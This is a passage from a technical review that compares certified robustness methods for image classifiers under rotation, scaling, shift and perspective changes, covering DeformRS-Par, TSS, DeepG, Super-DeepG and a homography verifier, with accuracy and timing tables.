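Three dedicated certificates could not replace this one because they belong to three different networks, and even a single network that withstands each change alone may fail when the changes occur together. Bounja and Sakat (2026) show in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations* that interpolation makes the joint effect hard to predict even for very small changes. Take a single white pixel on a black background. Moving the picture 0.3 pixels sideways in either direction dims that pixel by 30%. Suppose a rotation moves the pixel's sampling point 0.3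 pixels to the right and a shift moves it 0.3 pixels back. The pixel keeps its full brightness, but adding the two separate effects predicts a loss of 60%.

The error shrinks only in proportion to the movement, so it does not become negligible for tiny movements. Bounja and Sakat derive a correction from the image, the interpolation rule and the network's gradient. In a test on 256 photographs with 64 transformations each, they predicted whether the network's label would change. The correction reduced the share of wrong predictions from 11.97% to 10.23%. In a separate search on CIFAR-10, it led to 51 label changes, compared with 41 for the sum of separate effects. Neither result provides a certificate. Smoothing over affine parameters avoids the error because it classifies samples of the combined transformation instead of adding up separate effects.

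### Comparing DeformRS-Par with TSS

TSS, by Li and colleagues, is the closest competitor that also uses smoothing. For the smaller change of each kind, the table uses the TSS figures that Alfarra and colleagues quote, citing the 2020 preprint. For the larger changes, it uses figures from the version published in 2021.

| Largest change | CIFAR-10, DeformRS-Par | CIFAR-10, TSS | ImageNet, DeformRS-Par | ImageNet, TSS |
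|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 10° | 91.82% | 63.80% | 39.00% | 33.00% |
| Rotation by 30° | 88.75% | 63.6% | 34.8% | 30.4% |
| Scaling by 20% (ImageNet: 15%) | 90.30% | 58.40% | 42.80% | 31.00% |
| Scaling by 30% | 88.32% | 58.8% | 34.0% | 26.4% |
| Shift by 5 pixels | 88.80% | 84.80% | 48.20% | 63.30% |
| Shift by 20 pixels (ImageNet: 100) | below 27% | 80.8% | 0% | 50.0% |

The published version of TSS also raises one of the quoted figures, to 70.6% for CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, which cuts DeformRS-Par's lead from 28 points to 21. The ImageNet results have a sampling error of about four points either way, because Li and colleagues used 500 test images.

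TSS gives an image certificate, while DeformRS-Par gives only a parameter certificate. The two methods also use different noise for rotation and scaling. TSS adds noise to the pixel values, so its network must classify grainy images, while the DeformRS network only has to classify rotated or scaled ones. The ImageNet network that TSS uses for rotations is 46.2% accurate without any attack, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network. DeformRS-Par's lead on rotation and scaling therefore reflects a weaker guarantee and less disruptive noise, as well as any real advantage.

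For shifts, both methods add Gaussian noise to the distance and use the same formula for the radius, so the difference must come from the networks and the handling of the edges. Alfarra and colleagues blame the training of their ImageNet network. It classified only about 52% of images correctly at radius zero, which is already below TSS's certified accuracy at 5 pixels. The TSS network for shifts was 72.6% accurate. (The 48.20% also looks slightly too high, since none of the networks in the DeformRS appendix exceeds 47.60% even at 4 pixels.)

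At large shifts, how a method fills the uncovered edge of the image probably matters as much as training. TSS fills it with a mirror image of the picture. If DeformRS-Par fills it with black, the common default, a 20-pixel shift leaves only 12 of 32 columns visible. The filling also mattered for the perspective-change verifier in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*. When the camera turned sideways by up to 2.5 degrees, the verifier proved 34% of CIFAR-10 cases robust with black filling and 42% with reflection. The advantage of TSS at large shifts is less certain, however, because shifts with reflection do not add up exactly, although its proof assumes they do.

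TSS also compares certified accuracy with accuracy under actual attacks. When Li and colleagues searched for the worst rotation within 30 degrees on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 88.6% to 21.4%. The smoothed network kept 69.4% under the same kind of search, and its certified accuracy was 63.6%. On ImageNet, smoothing improved accuracy under attack for shifts, blur and brightness changes, but it gave almost no benefit for rotations and lowered accuracy for scalings. Under the worst scaling they found within 30%, the ordinary network was 49.8% accurate, while the smoothed network, which has the certificate, was 36.4% accurate.

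The DeformRS figures for ImageNet rotations leave out the appendix row that certifies angles beyond its stated noise range of 90 degrees. That stated range is probably wrong. The row's average radius is 73 degrees, which is consistent with the listed accuracies only if some radii reach at least 289 degrees. The noise must then have covered more than a full turn in total, which is wider than any range Alfarra and colleagues say they tried. The headline result of 39% at 10 degrees matches the next row, with a range of 108 degrees, so this error does not affect it.

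A large certified angle is not always desirable, either. On MNIST, with noise over the full circle, DeformRS-Par certified 87.52% of digits for rotations of up to 150 degrees. But a 6 turned by 180 degrees looks like a 9, and these two digits make up about a fifth of the test set. A guarantee that a nearly upside-down 6 is still a 6 is correct only if the handwriting alone distinguishes it from a 9.

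### A faster deterministic verifier

Deterministic methods for rotations and similar changes improved considerably in 2026. DeepG, the verifier that DeformRS beat on shear and rotation, bounds each pixel's value by two straight lines, one below and one above, as functions of the angle. For the lower line it takes three steps:

- It samples some angles, computes the pixel's value at each, and fits the highest line that stays below all of these values on average.
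- It computes a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the gap between the pixel's value and the line can change.
- It lowers the line enough to hold between the samples too.

Suppose the gap at the midpoint of a small interval is 0.02, the gap can change by at most 0.5 per degree, and the interval extends 0.05 degrees to either side. The gap could then fall to 0.02 − 0.5 × 0.05 = −0.005, so DeepG must lower the line by 0.005. DeepG fits each line with a linear program and refines the intervals one after another, which is slow.

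In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) replace both slow steps with a tool called Super-DeepG. They prove that the best line must touch at least one sampled value, so the tool can try each sampled point in turn and compute the best slope through it directly. It also divides the range into equal intervals from the start instead of refining them step by step, which lets a graphics card process all pixels and intervals in parallel.

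| Test | Clean accuracy | Certified | DeepG, seconds per image | Super-DeepG, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation by up to 30° | 98% | 98% | 211 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation by up to 10° | 74% | 65% | 2,390 | 7.6 |
| MNIST, shift by up to 1 pixel in each direction | 99% | 98% | 461 | 1.3 |

DeepG and Super-DeepG certified the same share of images in all three tests. Super-DeepG was up to 526 times faster, partly because it ran on a graphics card while DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. Sampling only 10 angles cut the CIFAR-10 time further, to 1.9 seconds, without losing any certificates.

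A faster tool can also be more precise, because it has time to split the range of angles into smaller pieces and prove each one separately. On MNIST rotations, Super-DeepG certified 86% of images with 6-degree pieces and 98% with 1-degree pieces. A 2024 method that fits several line segments to each pixel had certified 91% with 6-degree pieces. FGV, the fastest earlier tool, did well on networks trained specially for it, but on the CIFAR-10 network in the table it never certified more than 23% of images, however finely it split the range.

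Super-DeepG also works on TinyImageNet, a 200-class set of small photographs. For a network with no special training for rotation, it certified 18% of images against rotations of up to 5 degrees, taking 3.7 seconds per image. The 18% rate is low, but neither DeepG nor the 2024 method could handle this dataset.

In the DeformRS paper, Alfarra and colleagues probably understate their lead over DeepG for CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees. They report certified accuracy of 91.82% for DeformRS-Par and 87.80% for DeepG, a lead of 4 points, but Li and colleagues list 62.5% for DeepG in the same setting. When Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues ran DeepG on 100 images, it certified 65 of the 74 that the network classified correctly, or 87.8%. The 87.80% is therefore probably a share of the correctly classified images, while the 91.82% is a share of all images. Counting all 100 images, DeepG certified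 65%, which would make the lead about 27 points.

Despite this lead, smoothing isn't the better choice for every purpose, because a user who can accept 65% instead of 92% gets an image certificate that does not depend on sampling.

### Changes of perspective

The verifier for perspective changes, from May 2026, starts from the position of the camera. When a camera moves in front of a flat object, such as a road sign, a homography describes how the picture changes. It sends a point (u, v) to a new position whose horizontal coordinate is

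(h₁u + h₂v + h₃)/(h₇u + h₈v + h₉),

with a similar formula for the vertical one. For an affine map the denominator is always 1. In a homography it varies across the picture, which is why distant parts of a sign look smaller. It can also reach zero, where the formula breaks down and no Lipschitz constant exists. For a camera turning sideways, this happened only at angles between 72 and 90 degrees, far outside the tested range.

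The rest of the method resembles DeepG's, but it bounds each pixel's value with two line segments on each side instead of one. A mixed-integer solver then checks the network. For plain rotations, the bounds were up to 7% tighter than those of the 2024 method, and the tool computed them in up to 89% less time. The tool is still slow, since computing the bounds for perspective changes on CIFAR-10 took about half an hour on average.

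*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* reports the share of cases in which the network's correct answer provably stayed the same. Each test varied one aspect of the camera's pose by up to 5 degrees or one metre.

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Roll (turning about the line of sight) | 61% | 69% |
| Yaw (turning sideways) | 25% | 7% |
| Pitch (tilting up or down) | 5% | 10% |
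| Moving sideways | 73% | 83% |
| Moving forward | 50% | 21% |
| Moving vertically | 53% | 24% |

Rolling the camera rotates the picture, and under the paper's assumptions moving it sideways shears it. These two affine changes have the highest rates on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the rate is 69% for a roll of up to 5 degrees but 7% for a yaw of the same size, so a good result for rotations is a poor guide to how a network handles other camera movements.

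Networks for real tasks did worse. The tool certified no cases for networks that read German traffic signs, although 178 of those runs hit the time limit. For a classifier that tells pilots whether a runway is visible, the tool proved that the answer would not change on 16% of images when the camera moved by up to 10 centimetres, and on 1% when it turned by up to 1 degree. No one had trained that classifier for robustness, so the figures mostly show how much such training would need to achieve.

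### Do the new verifiers reach elastic warps?

Neither tool certifies elastic warps. Super-DeepG handles rotation, scaling, shearing and shifts, and Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues leave a broader set of transformations to future work. Homographies are more general than affine maps, but they keep straight lines straight, so they cannot describe a curled page.

The mathematics of Super-DeepG allows transformations with several parameters, and a cosine field is in one respect simpler than a rotation, because its displacements are linear in the coefficients. The main obstacle is the number of pieces into which the parameter ranges must be divided. For shifts of up to 1 pixel in each direction, Super-DeepG cut both ranges into ten parts and checked the 100 combinations in 1.3 seconds. Ten parts for each of the eight cosine coefficients would give 100 million combinations, which at the same speed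 would take about 15 days for a single digit. Two parts each would give only 256 combinations, but the straight-line bounds would be looser because they would have to cover much wider ranges.
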